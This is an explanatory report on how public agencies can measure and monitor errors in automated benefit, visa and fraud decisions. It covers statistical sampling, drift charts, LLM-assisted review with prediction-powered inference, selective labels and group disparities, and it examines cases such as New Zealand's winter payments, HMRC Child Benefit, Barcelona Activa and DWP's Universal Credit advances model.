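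That doubt can be large. An agency can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing in files whose correct outcome a senior panel has already determined. If it picks 500 such files at random, perhaps 25 will contain an error. Reviewers who catch 15 of the 25 have a catch rate of 60%, but with so few errors to test on, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the corrected error rate could be from 3.8% to 7.7%. The agency could estimate the catch rate more precisely by including more files with known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for allocating the test cases to make the final range as narrow as possible.

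### Agreement between reviewers

Sometimes even a panel cannot determine the right answer. Ho, Marcus and Ray note in their ACUS report that adjudicators must make tough judgement calls when the facts are difficult, even where the law is clear. The agency can at least measure how often two reviewers agree by giving both the same files.

The obvious measure is the percentage of files on which they agree, but it looks impressive whenever errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each fault 40 of the same 1,000 files, and only 20 files appear on both lists. They agree on those 20 and on the 940 that neither faulted, which is 96% of the total. Two reviewers who each picked 40 files blindfold would agree on about 92%, though. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this:

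kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers' chance-corrected agreement is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In this example, an agency that used either reviewer alone would report an error rate of 4%. The rate would be 2% if it counted only the files that both reviewers faulted, and 6% if it counted every file that either faulted. That range is wider than the margin of error from sampling, and checking more files would not narrow it. Publishing both the 2% and 6% figures would be more honest than publishing the 4% alone. Disagreement on this scale may also mean that the rule is unclear. In that case, the programmers had to choose one reading when they wrote the code, and the reviewers may prefer another.

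Reviewers' standards can also change over time. A new head of quality who insists on stricter reviews will raise the measured error rate even though the software hasn't changed. Agencies can detect this by mixing the same batch of old files into reviewers' work every few months without telling them. If reviewers find errors in more of those files than they used to, their standards have become stricter.

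### Tracking the rate from month to month

The agency needs a rule to tell a real rise in the monthly error rate from chance variation. The usual tool is the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to monitor factory output. It plots each month's rate against a limit, normally set three standard deviations above the usual rate. This version is called a "three-sigma chart" because statisticians write the standard deviation as the Greek letter sigma.

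Suppose an agency checks 500 decisions a month and normally finds errors in about ten, or 2%. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is 0.63 percentage points, so the limit is 3.9%, and the chart gives an alarm when reviewers find 20 errors or more. While the true rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 27 years.

Now suppose that a change to the software raises the true rate to 3%. Reviewers will find 15 errors in an average month, still well below the limit. In any one month the chance of 20 or more is only about 12%, so the alarm takes about eight months on average. If the software makes a million decisions a month, it makes 10,000 extra errors in each of those months, some 80,000 before the chart gives its signal. The wait depends a great deal on how many decisions the agency checks:

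| Decisions checked each month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Average wait after a rise from 2% to 3% | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8 | About 28 months | About 280,000 |
| 500 | 20 | About 8 months | About 80,000 |
| 2,000 | 59 | Under 2 months | Under 20,000 |

Agencies under pressure tend to check decisions less thoroughly. Officials at US Citizenship and Immigration Services told Ho, Marcus and Ray that its appeals office had cut back supervisory review of some officers' draft decisions as caseloads rose. Those decisions were made by people, but checking software takes up the same reviewers' time.

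An agency can get an earlier warning from the same 500 files by using a cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. This chart combines results from successive months, so it can detect a run of slightly bad months that a control chart, which treats each month separately, would miss. The agency picks a number between the ten errors it expects at a 2% error rate and the 15 it would expect at 3%, say 12. Each month it adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts 12, resetting the total to zero if it would fall below zero. The chart gives an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold, in this example also 12.

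For example, if reviewers found 15, 13, 18 and 14 errors in four successive months, the total would go from 3 to 4, then 10, then 12, and the alarm would come in the fourth month. None of those months would have set off an alarm on the three-sigma chart. With these settings, the cumulative-sum chart takes four or five months on average to detect the rise to 3%, and gives false alarms about as rarely as the three-sigma chart. The earlier detection would spare about 35,000 people a wrong decision if the agency acted on the alarm. The advantage shrinks when the change is large, since a jump to 10% would set off either chart within the first month.

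Both charts detect only change. If software has decided 10% of cases wrongly since its launch, 10% becomes the usual rate and neither chart will flag it. New Zealand's suspensions of the Winter Energy Payment were wrong from the first week, so a chart of them would have had no sound period to compare against. To catch a fault like that, an agency needs an absolute standard for an acceptable error rate and reviewers who check the first decisions before the software makes many more.

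### Changes in the cases coming in

Drift can also show up in the applications themselves, before reviewers have decided a single one again. The agency can compare the mix of cases now, such as the share of visa applications that come from students, with the mix in an earlier period. A common measure, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index. For each category of case, the analyst calculates

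(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

and adds up the results, where ln is the natural logarithm. An index of zero means that the mix has not changed, and by convention analysts treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift.

The other half of the New Zealand case gives some idea of how such a comparison might have helped. MSD expected about a third of the people who returned their forms to report a change in their circumstances, but it says around 80% did. The same calculation, with the forecast in place of an earlier period, gives an index of about 0.97, nearly four times the customary threshold.

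The difference mattered because software could process a form only if the client submitted it online and reported no change, and staff had to process the rest. Waatea News reports that only about 46% of reviews came in digitally, fewer than the ministry had assumed. A backlog built up as due dates passed, and some people who had returned their forms lost their payments before anyone had read them. The backlog affected 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were owed $390 on average, and 11,990 on supplementary assistance, who were owed $140, with some people in both groups. MSD attributes the backlog to poor forecasting of the workload, which was certainly a human mistake, but the automatic stop turned a delay in reading forms into a loss of income.

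MSD did not know at first how many people the backlog had affected, so its staff checked 51,000 client files one by one. MSD could have calculated an index of incoming cases from the first few weeks' returns, using only the forms themselves. That index would not have given the number of people affected, because it shows only whether the work has changed, not whether any decision is wrong. The agency also needs to log the reason for every automatic suspension, so that staff do not have to open 51,000 files to count the people who had returned their forms.

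Automated decisions can get worse even when the mix of cases stays the same. If parliament amends the rules and nobody updates the code, the same kinds of people will apply as before and the index will stay near zero, but the software will give more and more of them the wrong answer. Only deciding a sample of cases afresh will reveal these errors.

### Language models as first reviewers

Reviewers' time limits every method described so far. A large language model could go further than the US Social Security Administration's checking software by deciding each sampled case again. This would cost a tiny fraction of what a human reviewer costs, so an agency could check 20,000 files instead of 500. However, the model may err more often in one direction, and a larger sample would not correct that bias.

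Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by having people check a small random sample that the model has also reviewed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the sum for a yes-or-no verdict:

corrected rate = model's rate on the large sample − (model's rate on the small sample − human reviewers' rate on the small sample)

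For example, a model might review 20,000 decisions and flag 1,000 (5%) as wrong. Human reviewers then re-decide a separate random sample of 500 cases and find 20 errors (4.0%). The model flags 23 of the same 500 decisions (4.6%), made up of 17 of the 20 errors and six sound decisions. It therefore overstates the error rate in this sample by 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting that from 5% gives a corrected estimate of 4.4%.

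The reviewers' 500 files alone would have given an estimate of 4.0%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Using the model as well reduces the margin to about 1.2 points. Without the model, human reviewers would have had to check roughly twice as many files to get the same margin.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the corrected rate is right on average however bad the model is, as long as the two samples are independent and come from the same set of decisions. This rules out reusing human checks from last year or from a different benefit. A bad model does make the estimate less precise, and when errors are rare, even a fairly accurate model can do this. Suppose the model caught the same 17 errors but wrongly faulted 19 of the 480 sound decisions, about 4%. The margin would then be 1.9 points, slightly worse than without the model. A refinement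 called PPI++ prevents most of this loss by giving the model's verdicts a weight between zero and one, depending on how useful they are. With enough human-checked cases, the result should be at least as precise as the human sample alone, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

The same paper tested corrected comparisons in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to find. False positives stayed at the intended level even when the simulated model had several biases at once, whereas standard tests on the uncorrected verdicts showed differences that did not exist. For an agency comparing two groups of claimants, a false positive would be an apparent disparity caused by the reviewing model rather than the decisions.

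*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the method performs poorly with very few human-checked cases, and sets a minimum of 15 for its software. That minimum is much too low for public decisions. At an error rate of 4%, more than half of all samples of 15 would contain no errors, and an agency with such a sample would learn nothing about how many errors the model misses.

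The examples an agency includes in a model's instructions can also affect its judgments. People often give a language model a few worked examples before asking it to judge new cases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the balance of accepted and rejected examples while the model judged the same answers to two sets of questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the model's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on one set and 19.5 points higher on the other. When the examples leaned equally towards rejection, the model's verdicts stayed close to the human ones. The experiment used only one answering model and one judging model and ran each condition once, so the size of the effect could easily be different for benefit or visa files.

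An agency could make this mistake without noticing if it drew its examples at random from past reviews. With a 4% error rate, about 24 in every 25 examples would be sound decisions, and the model might mark wrong decisions as correct as a result. In the experiment, balancing the examples and averaging over several different sets removed the inflation but did not make the model's judgment of any particular answer reliable. A human reviewer would still have to look at a case before the agency reopened it or told a claimant that it had been right to refuse her claim.

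## Which errors does monitoring miss?

A sample can reveal a wrong decision only if the decision was on the list the agency sampled from and a reviewer can recognise it as wrong. Some errors fail one of these conditions, so the agency will miss them however many files it checks.

### Claims that the model passed

Suppose a fraud model scores a million benefit claims and refers 20,000 to officials, who find 6,000 of them wrong. That is 30% of referrals, but nobody has checked the 980,000 claims the model passed. Officials then check a control sample of 1,000 of those and find ten wrong, or 1%, which implies about 9,800 wrong claims among all the claims passed. The model has therefore found only about 38% of the wrong claims.

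Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. An exact calculation, which suits rare errors better than the formula given earlier, puts the number missed between about 4,700 and 18,000, so the agency couldn't be certain that it had missed more errors than the 6,000 it caught. If it checked 4,000 passed claims and found 40 wrong, the range would narrow to roughly 7,000 to 13,000. That would show that it had missed more than it caught, and the checks would take a fifth of the work that the referrals do.

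Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, a "label" being a recorded outcome. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in a 2018 study. The standard example is bail: a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

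Y = Z × Y*

Here Y* is the true status of a claim (1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is in order), Z is 1 if somebody checked the claim and 0 if nobody did, and Y is the entry in the database. A zero entry can mean that an official found the claim in order or that no official checked it. An analyst who assumes that every zero means the claim was in order will count the 9,800 misses as successes.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard methods of giving extra weight to checked claims that resemble the unchecked ones often fail, even if the database contains everything the officials knew. If officials never open a claim that scores below the threshold, there are no checked low-scoring claims to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* has to make two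 assumptions to get an exact answer from selectively checked data: that every kind of case had some chance of a check, and that this chance depended only on recorded facts. Without those assumptions, the data give only a partial answer. A control sample satisfies both assumptions because the agency picks its cases at random.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a different workaround, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and uses the model to select the riskiest for detention until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with the stricter judge's results. This avoids guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the method needs several decision-makers of differing strictness with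 comparable cases, and a benefits model usually applies one threshold to everybody.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) works out the conditions under which a random audit sample can establish an upper bound on hidden errors in automated fraud decisions. Each case must have the same chance of selection, regardless of whether the decision was wrong, so staff can't swap a difficult file for an easy one. The agency must choose which months to count before seeing the errors. It must also set a limit in advance on how far the error rate could drift during the period, and the audit can't confirm that this limit is right. The audits were simulated, so the paper is better evidence on the statistics than on whether a busy office would keep to the conditions.

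Control samples also burden innocent people. In the example, 990 of the 1,000 claimants had done nothing wrong, and some of them may have had to send in bank statements to show it. For some decisions, even a willing agency cannot learn what the outcome would have been. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where certain outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for families the agency has chosen to investigate. After a visa refusal, a reviewer can check whether the applicant met the rules on the day, but to learn whether refused applicants would have overstayed, the agency would have to let in some people it wanted to refuse. Monitoring is therefore much easier for decisions that apply eligibility rules than for decisions that predict behaviour.

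The gap also affects trials of new software. When an agency tests a model on its officials' old files, the data come from the decision system the agency hopes to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

### Appeals, and people who never apply

An agency that relies on appeals instead of a sample will miss some errors, even though appeals arrive without any effort on its part and a judge decides whether each decision was right. Ho, Marcus and Ray, in their report for ACUS, quote Mashaw's description of appeals as "mysteriously selective". People tend to appeal when they expect to win, but others with good cases lack a lawyer or the money to continue. The law also often gives a right of appeal only to people who were refused, so a tribunal rarely sees a wrongful grant. The report covers decisions made by officials, but the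 same distortions apply when a program makes the decision.

Monitoring based on appeals can miss enough errors to reverse a comparison between two benefits. Suppose each benefit has 100,000 refusals a year. On the first, 5% of refusals are wrong and a fifth of the wrongly refused claimants appeal. On the second, 10% are wrong but only one in 20 of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, perhaps because these claimants are sicker. On both, 2% of the correctly refused claimants also appeal. A tribunal that never made a mistake would overturn 1,000 refusals of the first benefit and 500 of the second, which is 34% and 22% of the appeals. The second benefit would look better on both the number and the share of refusals overturned on appeal, although it has twice as many wrong refusals.

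A decision that nobody appeals can still be wrong. One study cited in the ACUS report found that errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases. An agency needs a random sample to estimate its error rate, but appeals can still help it find problems, for instance when one issue or office suddenly accounts for an unusual share of successful challenges.

Monitoring can miss people who never complete an application, because they leave no file for an auditor to sample and have no decision to appeal. A stern warning about fraud may deter them, or they may give up at the online form's identity check. If an intrusive new check drives away claimants with complicated lives, the measured error rate may even fall, because the remaining claims are simpler. The best available remedy is to compare applicants with a census or household survey. If 10,000 households in a district appear to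 qualify and only 6,000 have applied, the agency can investigate why the other 4,000 have not. The comparison alone doesn't explain the gap, since some of those households may not want the benefit.

### Reviewers who repeat the mistake

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped families' Child Benefit because data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. The crackdown affected 23,000 families, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. Short of experienced staff, HMRC had also removed a check against PAYE records, which list the tax taken from people's wages and could have shown that a parent still worked in Britain. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office, which audits central government, thought HMRC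 had been right to look for innovative solutions.

A reviewer with only the same data would have repeated the mistake, as with the Brazilian woman's incomplete contribution record. The measured error rate could have been close to zero while children in Britain went without the money. To catch such an error, the reviewer needs a source that the original decision did not use, such as the wage records or a phone call to the parent.

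Calling every claimant is expensive, but an agency can call some of those in the sample. Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in 1,000 files from the paperwork alone, a rate of 2%. They then contact a random 100 of the other 980 claimants and find four more errors. At that rate, there would be about 39 errors among the 980, for a total of 59 and an overall rate of 5.9%. By this estimate, reviewers found only about a third of the errors from the paperwork. The new estimate is rough because it rests on just four cases, but it is enough to show that publishing the 2% alone would not have been safe.

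A reviewer who applies the same unlawful rule as the original decision will not detect the error, even with perfect data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged income without legal authority, could have scored very well in a test of whether each debt matched the formula. Reviewers can miss a miscalculation for the same reason. *1.7 Million State Pensioners Affected By HMRC Error* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that HMRC apologised in June 2026 for an error that had led 1.7 million pensioners to overpay tax. A reviewer who took HMRC's own calculation as the reference would have reproduced each wrong bill.

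The remedy is to have somebody outside the project work out the reference decision from the statute, without using the software's specification. Agencies should also closely study appeals about what the law means. Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate, but if a tribunal holds that a rule is unlawful, its reasoning may apply to every decision made under that rule, so one such case can reveal more than a review of 10,000 files.

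### Groups that disappear in the average

Software might decide 2% of most people's claims wrongly but 30% of claims from people who have worked in two countries. If this group makes up 1% of claimants, its errors add 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, bringing it to just under 2.3%. A random sample of 1,000 claims has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the agency could not reliably detect the difference in the overall rate. The sample would include about ten claims from the group, of which about three would be wrongly decided. That proportion would look odd, but only to someone who thought to sort the files by employment history.

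Stratified sampling solves this problem once an agency suspects a particular group. Checking 200 of the group's files would measure the 30% error rate to within about 6.5 percentage points. Searching for groups without a prior suspicion carries a greater risk of false findings. Five age bands, two sexes and ten regions make 100 combinations, and at the usual 95% confidence level about five would appear to differ from the rest by chance alone. The agency therefore has to require stronger evidence for each comparison or confirm the result with new files.

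The choice of measure can also hide a disparity. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) studies systems that rank people by need and serve the top categories first. For example, suppose 1,000 homeless people are split evenly between groups A and B. The highest category contains 90 people from A and ten from B, and everybody else is in the second. If a category has more people than homes, the homes are shared by lot within it. With 550 homes, 59% of A and 51% of B get one on average. With only ten homes, 1.8% of A and 0.2% of B do. The gap is smaller with ten homes, at 1.6 percentage points instead of eight, but a person from A is nine times as likely as a person from B to get a home, compared with about 1.2 times as likely when there are 550.

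Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the relative gap can grow without limit as resources run out, even if the system treats everyone within a category alike. An agency that reports the gap only in percentage points could report that equality had improved in the year it cut most of the places, so it should publish the ratio as well.

The agency cannot make any of these comparisons for people whose group it has not recorded, a problem that also arose with a British benefits model. Suppose a review of 1,000 decisions includes 380 women and 380 men, with 38 errors in each group, and 240 people of unknown sex, with 36 errors. The error rate is 10% for both recorded groups. But if half of these 240 people are women, and all 36 errors affected those women, the true rates would be 14.8% for women and 7.6% for men. That is the worst case, and the true gap is probably smaller. The agency can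 narrow the possibilities by asking a random sample of the unrecorded people which group they belong to, and safeguarding their answers.

### Money overpaid and money never paid

An agency that samples its payment records will find people it paid too much or too little, but not people it wrongly refused, because they have no payment on record. This imbalance is convenient for the agency, since overpayments appear in its accounts as losses and wrongful refusals look like savings.

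Budgets and publicity can also draw attention away from wrongful refusals. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies American welfare systems partly by the figures that agencies use to justify them. Some agencies cite money saved and violations detected, while others cite people reached and harm prevented. Figures on savings and violations can be accurate even if they leave out every wrongful refusal.

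An agency that examines generous decisions more closely than harsh ones will find more wrongful grants, and its adjudicators may learn to refuse when in doubt. In 1984, for example, a federal court criticised a Social Security Administration programme that reviewed disability decisions made by human judges. According to the ACUS report, the court objected to an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the agency was using the programme to reduce the number of awards.

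The remedy is to draw a second sample from refusals, reductions and terminations and publish its error rate separately. Brazil's audit court did this when it checked automatic refusals at the INSS. Combining the two rates would undo much of the benefit, because readers could no longer tell who the errors had harmed.

### A job service examined from end to end

Many of these blind spots occurred together at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches jobseekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell audited the whole process for the auditing company Eticas.ai (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

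Officials and software share the work over seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst turns the job description into keywords and filters. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, and picks a shortlist from the matching profiles it returns. The employer interviews and hires. Nobody records the keywords, the analyst's reasons, or the candidates the search left out. The platform's ranking method is secret, even from the agency.

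An auditor who compared only the first and last figures would have found nothing wrong. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. (The agency does not systematically collect results after the shortlist, so the hiring figure may be incomplete.) The shortlists were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
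|---|---|---|---|
| Paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, though neither EU nor Spanish law has such a threshold. The ratios for the middle-paid and full-time jobs are both below 0.80.

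Even a thorough check of the shortlists would have missed a difference that arose one step earlier, when people were matched to vacancies. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of those 15.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data contained effectively none of them. This was the largest absence, and it was not visible at any stage. Galdón-Clavell discovered it by comparing the candidates with an official labour force survey. The older jobseekers may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Non-binary candidates appeared in only 285 pairings, far too few to affect any average. The analysts shortlisted them 3.51%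 of the time, compared with 11.89% for men, and forwarded none to an employer.

The audit's result would also have depended on its date. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each job, so the narrower gap is weak evidence of fairer treatment.

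The audit is good evidence that checking the end result can miss disparities inside a process, but much weaker evidence about what causes them. The data include nothing on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lack gender. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody logged whether they did. Galdón-Clavell therefore does not attribute the disparities to the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates. The results may also be less certain than they look, because the significance tests treat each pairing as independent even though the same person can appear in many of them.

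### Reports from the people affected

Claimants may notice a fault that no auditor has thought to look for. In New Zealand, clients were asking about their missing winter payments long before the ministry classified the suspensions as errors. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports of such problems systematically. Anyone affected by a particular system could submit a report, an administrator would look for patterns as reports accumulated, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the agency itself, a customer of the software supplier or an outside organisation.

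Dai and colleagues take as their model the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, where staff look for reactions that occur unusually often after a given vaccine. Analysis of its reports helped to establish that heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was mainly a risk for younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, so individual customers get answers. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from such patterns.

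The difficulty is that reports, like appeals, come from people who choose to make them. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, shows how much an administrator can conclude anyway. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system:

relative harm ≥ (share of reports / share of population) / b

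Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The number b is the most reports per harmful event that the group could make, as a multiple of the average. If people who need an interpreter are 4% of claimants but 7% of reporters, they are over-represented 1.75 times. If b is 1.25, they suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average claimant. If b is 2, the bound drops to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that they are worse off.

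The administrator cannot estimate b from the reports alone, so has to assume it or estimate it from other data. The test is also one-sided, because a low share of reports does not rule out harm. A group with 4% of claimants and 2% of reports could still suffer twice the average harm if its members are a quarter as likely to report it as the average claimant. The method updates the comparison as each report arrives and limits false alarms across many groups. When applied to vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the original data.

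Evidence from cities suggests that reporting rates can vary a good deal. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes research on complaints about local problems in New York, which found that richer neighbourhoods report at systematically higher rates. Other researchers estimated under-reporting from duplicate reports. If several people quickly report the same fallen tree, residents there probably report most fallen trees, and a nearby street with similar reporting habits but no reports probably has no fallen trees. This method would be hard to apply to benefits, because usually only one person could report a wrongful refusal.

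Combining reports with inspections looks more promising. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared a model that learned from residents' reports alone with one that also used official inspection ratings. The first model's predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with the true ratings (1 would be a perfect match), and the second's had a correlation of 0.53. A benefits agency could review a random sample of decisions in place of inspections. It could use reports to choose which rules and groups to sample more heavily, and use the reviewed files to estimate the error rate. It would still have to rely on the sample alone to find wrongful grants, since few people complain about receiving money they were not owed.

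## What did monitoring of a British benefits model find, and what changed?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) monitors one of its risk models with a control sample and comparisons between groups, and it has published some of the results. The model scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and an advance is a loan to help with bills until then. In 2024-25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

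### From request to decision

DWP used to pay an advance only after staff had met the claimant and checked their circumstances. Fraud grew after DWP began taking requests online. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported that DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases by the end of 2019, a finding DWP quoted in its data protection assessment of the model. The cases were worth an estimated £98 million to £147 million, assuming an average fraudulent advance of £1,000 or £1,500.

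The model went live in 2021 as one of several new controls. It is a classifier fitted to the outcomes of past requests, and it estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, an official reviews the available information when that probability is high enough, and approves or declines the request before any money goes out. DWP pays most other requests the same day, unless a different fraud control stops them.

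The official does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control sample that includes requests the model rated as low-risk, so an official cannot assume that every file is suspicious. This is better than showing reviewers the software's answer, but how well it works depends on the proportion of low-risk files, which DWP has not published. If only one file in 50 were a low-risk control, officials would soon learn that nearly every file they saw had been flagged as suspicious.

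If the official declines a request, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim. Under the definition used here, these decisions are automated because the model's score largely determines whose request an official examines. DWP says there is "no automated decision making" because an official always decides.

### The results for 2024-25

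DWP published its comparison of groups in July 2025, in a fairness assessment with the same title as the later record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). "Risking disparity" compares groups by the share of their requests that the model marked as high-risk, and "outcome disparity" by the share of those referrals that an official then refused. DWP counts a refused referral as correct, so it judges the model against the official's decision.

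DWP divides each group's share by the share for a comparator, the group with the most requests. A result of 2 means the group's share is twice the comparator's, and DWP calls a difference "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25. It counted one randomly chosen request per claimant so that people who applied repeatedly would not count more than others.

| Group | Comparator | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that officials uphold a referral |
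|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

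The model referred requests from non-UK nationals more than twice as often as those from UK nationals, and officials upheld the referrals at almost the same rate for both groups. The pattern was worse for people aged 55 to 65, whom the model referred 2.80 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, although officials upheld those referrals only 0.58 times as often. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the ratio of 0.97.

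The startling figure of 49.24 concerns very few people. Those aged 66 and over made up 0.1% of the data, because people of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after a transfer from tax credits. DWP advises caution about the result, but it is still a reason to review those people's files, since a group that small would take little time to check in full.

By DWP's count, age was the only protected characteristic (one on which the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination) that it measured. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions on topics such as ethnicity, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given a usable answer. Too few of the claimants whom the model marked as high-risk had done so. The threshold reduces the risk of misleading results, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. It also means DWP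 does not know whether the model refers Black or disabled claimants disproportionately often.

DWP did not count nationality as a protected characteristic because it said the Act merely refers to it. That is doubtful, because section 9 of the Act defines race as including nationality. The 2.27 figure may therefore be evidence about a protected characteristic, although a difference in referral rates doesn't prove unlawful discrimination.

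### Are matching measures a good sign?

DWP calls an outcome "good" when both measures are above the comparator's or both are below. It reasons that if requests from a certain group contain more fraud, a working model should refer that group more often, and officials should confirm the suspicion. By this standard, the results were good for couples, people who reported an illness and the two youngest age groups, but not for older claimants or non-UK nationals. DWP conceded that for the older groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

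The standard leaves out the people whose requests were in order. Say the model refers a share r of UK nationals' requests, and officials uphold a share p of those referrals. The share of UK nationals' requests that the model refers wrongly is then r × (1 − p). For non-UK nationals it is 2.27r × (1 − 0.97p). Dividing the second by the first removes r and leaves

2.27 × (1 − 0.97p) / (1 − p)

This can never be less than 2.27, whatever p is, because 1 − 0.97p is never smaller than 1 − p. So for every 100 wrongly referred requests among a given number from UK nationals, there were at least 227 among the same number from non-UK nationals. (The 0.97 is itself an estimate. If the true figure were exactly 1, the answer would be 2.27 for every value of p, and if it were a little above 1, the answer would be slightly lower.)

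DWP published the ratios between groups but not p itself. The same calculation for other groups gives these results, each relative to the group's own comparator:

| Wrong referrals per request scored | If officials uphold 10% of the comparator's referrals | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.98 |
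| Couples | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.46 |

The youngest claimants passed DWP's test, but the model wrongly referred them more often than it did people aged 35 to 44, unless officials upheld about two thirds or more of the older group's referrals. Couples also passed, because the model referred them slightly less often than single people and officials upheld far fewer of the couples' referrals. That is an odd outcome to call good, because a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a referral of a single person, which suggests there were weak grounds for referring couples at all.

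Matching measures don't establish the stronger conclusion DWP also draws from them, that the model marks a group as high-risk at a rate consistent with the fraud present in its requests. For example, two groups might each make 100,000 requests, 4,000 of them fraudulent. If the model referred 1,000 requests from the first group and 2,000 from the second, and officials upheld 10% of both, they would find 100 frauds in the first group and 200 in the second. The second group would seem to contain twice as much fraud, although both contain the same amount and the model would have missed 3,900 frauds in the first and 3,800 in the second. To find this out, DWP would have to compare the low-risk requests in its control sample by group, and it has published no such comparison.

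Comparing hit rates gives a better defence of the nationality result than the one DWP offered. Economists who study police searches often compare the share of searches in each group that find something, because this hit rate should be lower for a group that officers search on weaker evidence. Referred requests from non-UK nationals were about as likely to be refusable as those from UK nationals, so the model did not obviously refer them on weaker evidence. But hit rates don't measure how many honest people are referred, and honest non-UK nationals still faced extra checks. Claimants aged 55 to 65 had both a low hit rate and a high rate of honest people being referred.

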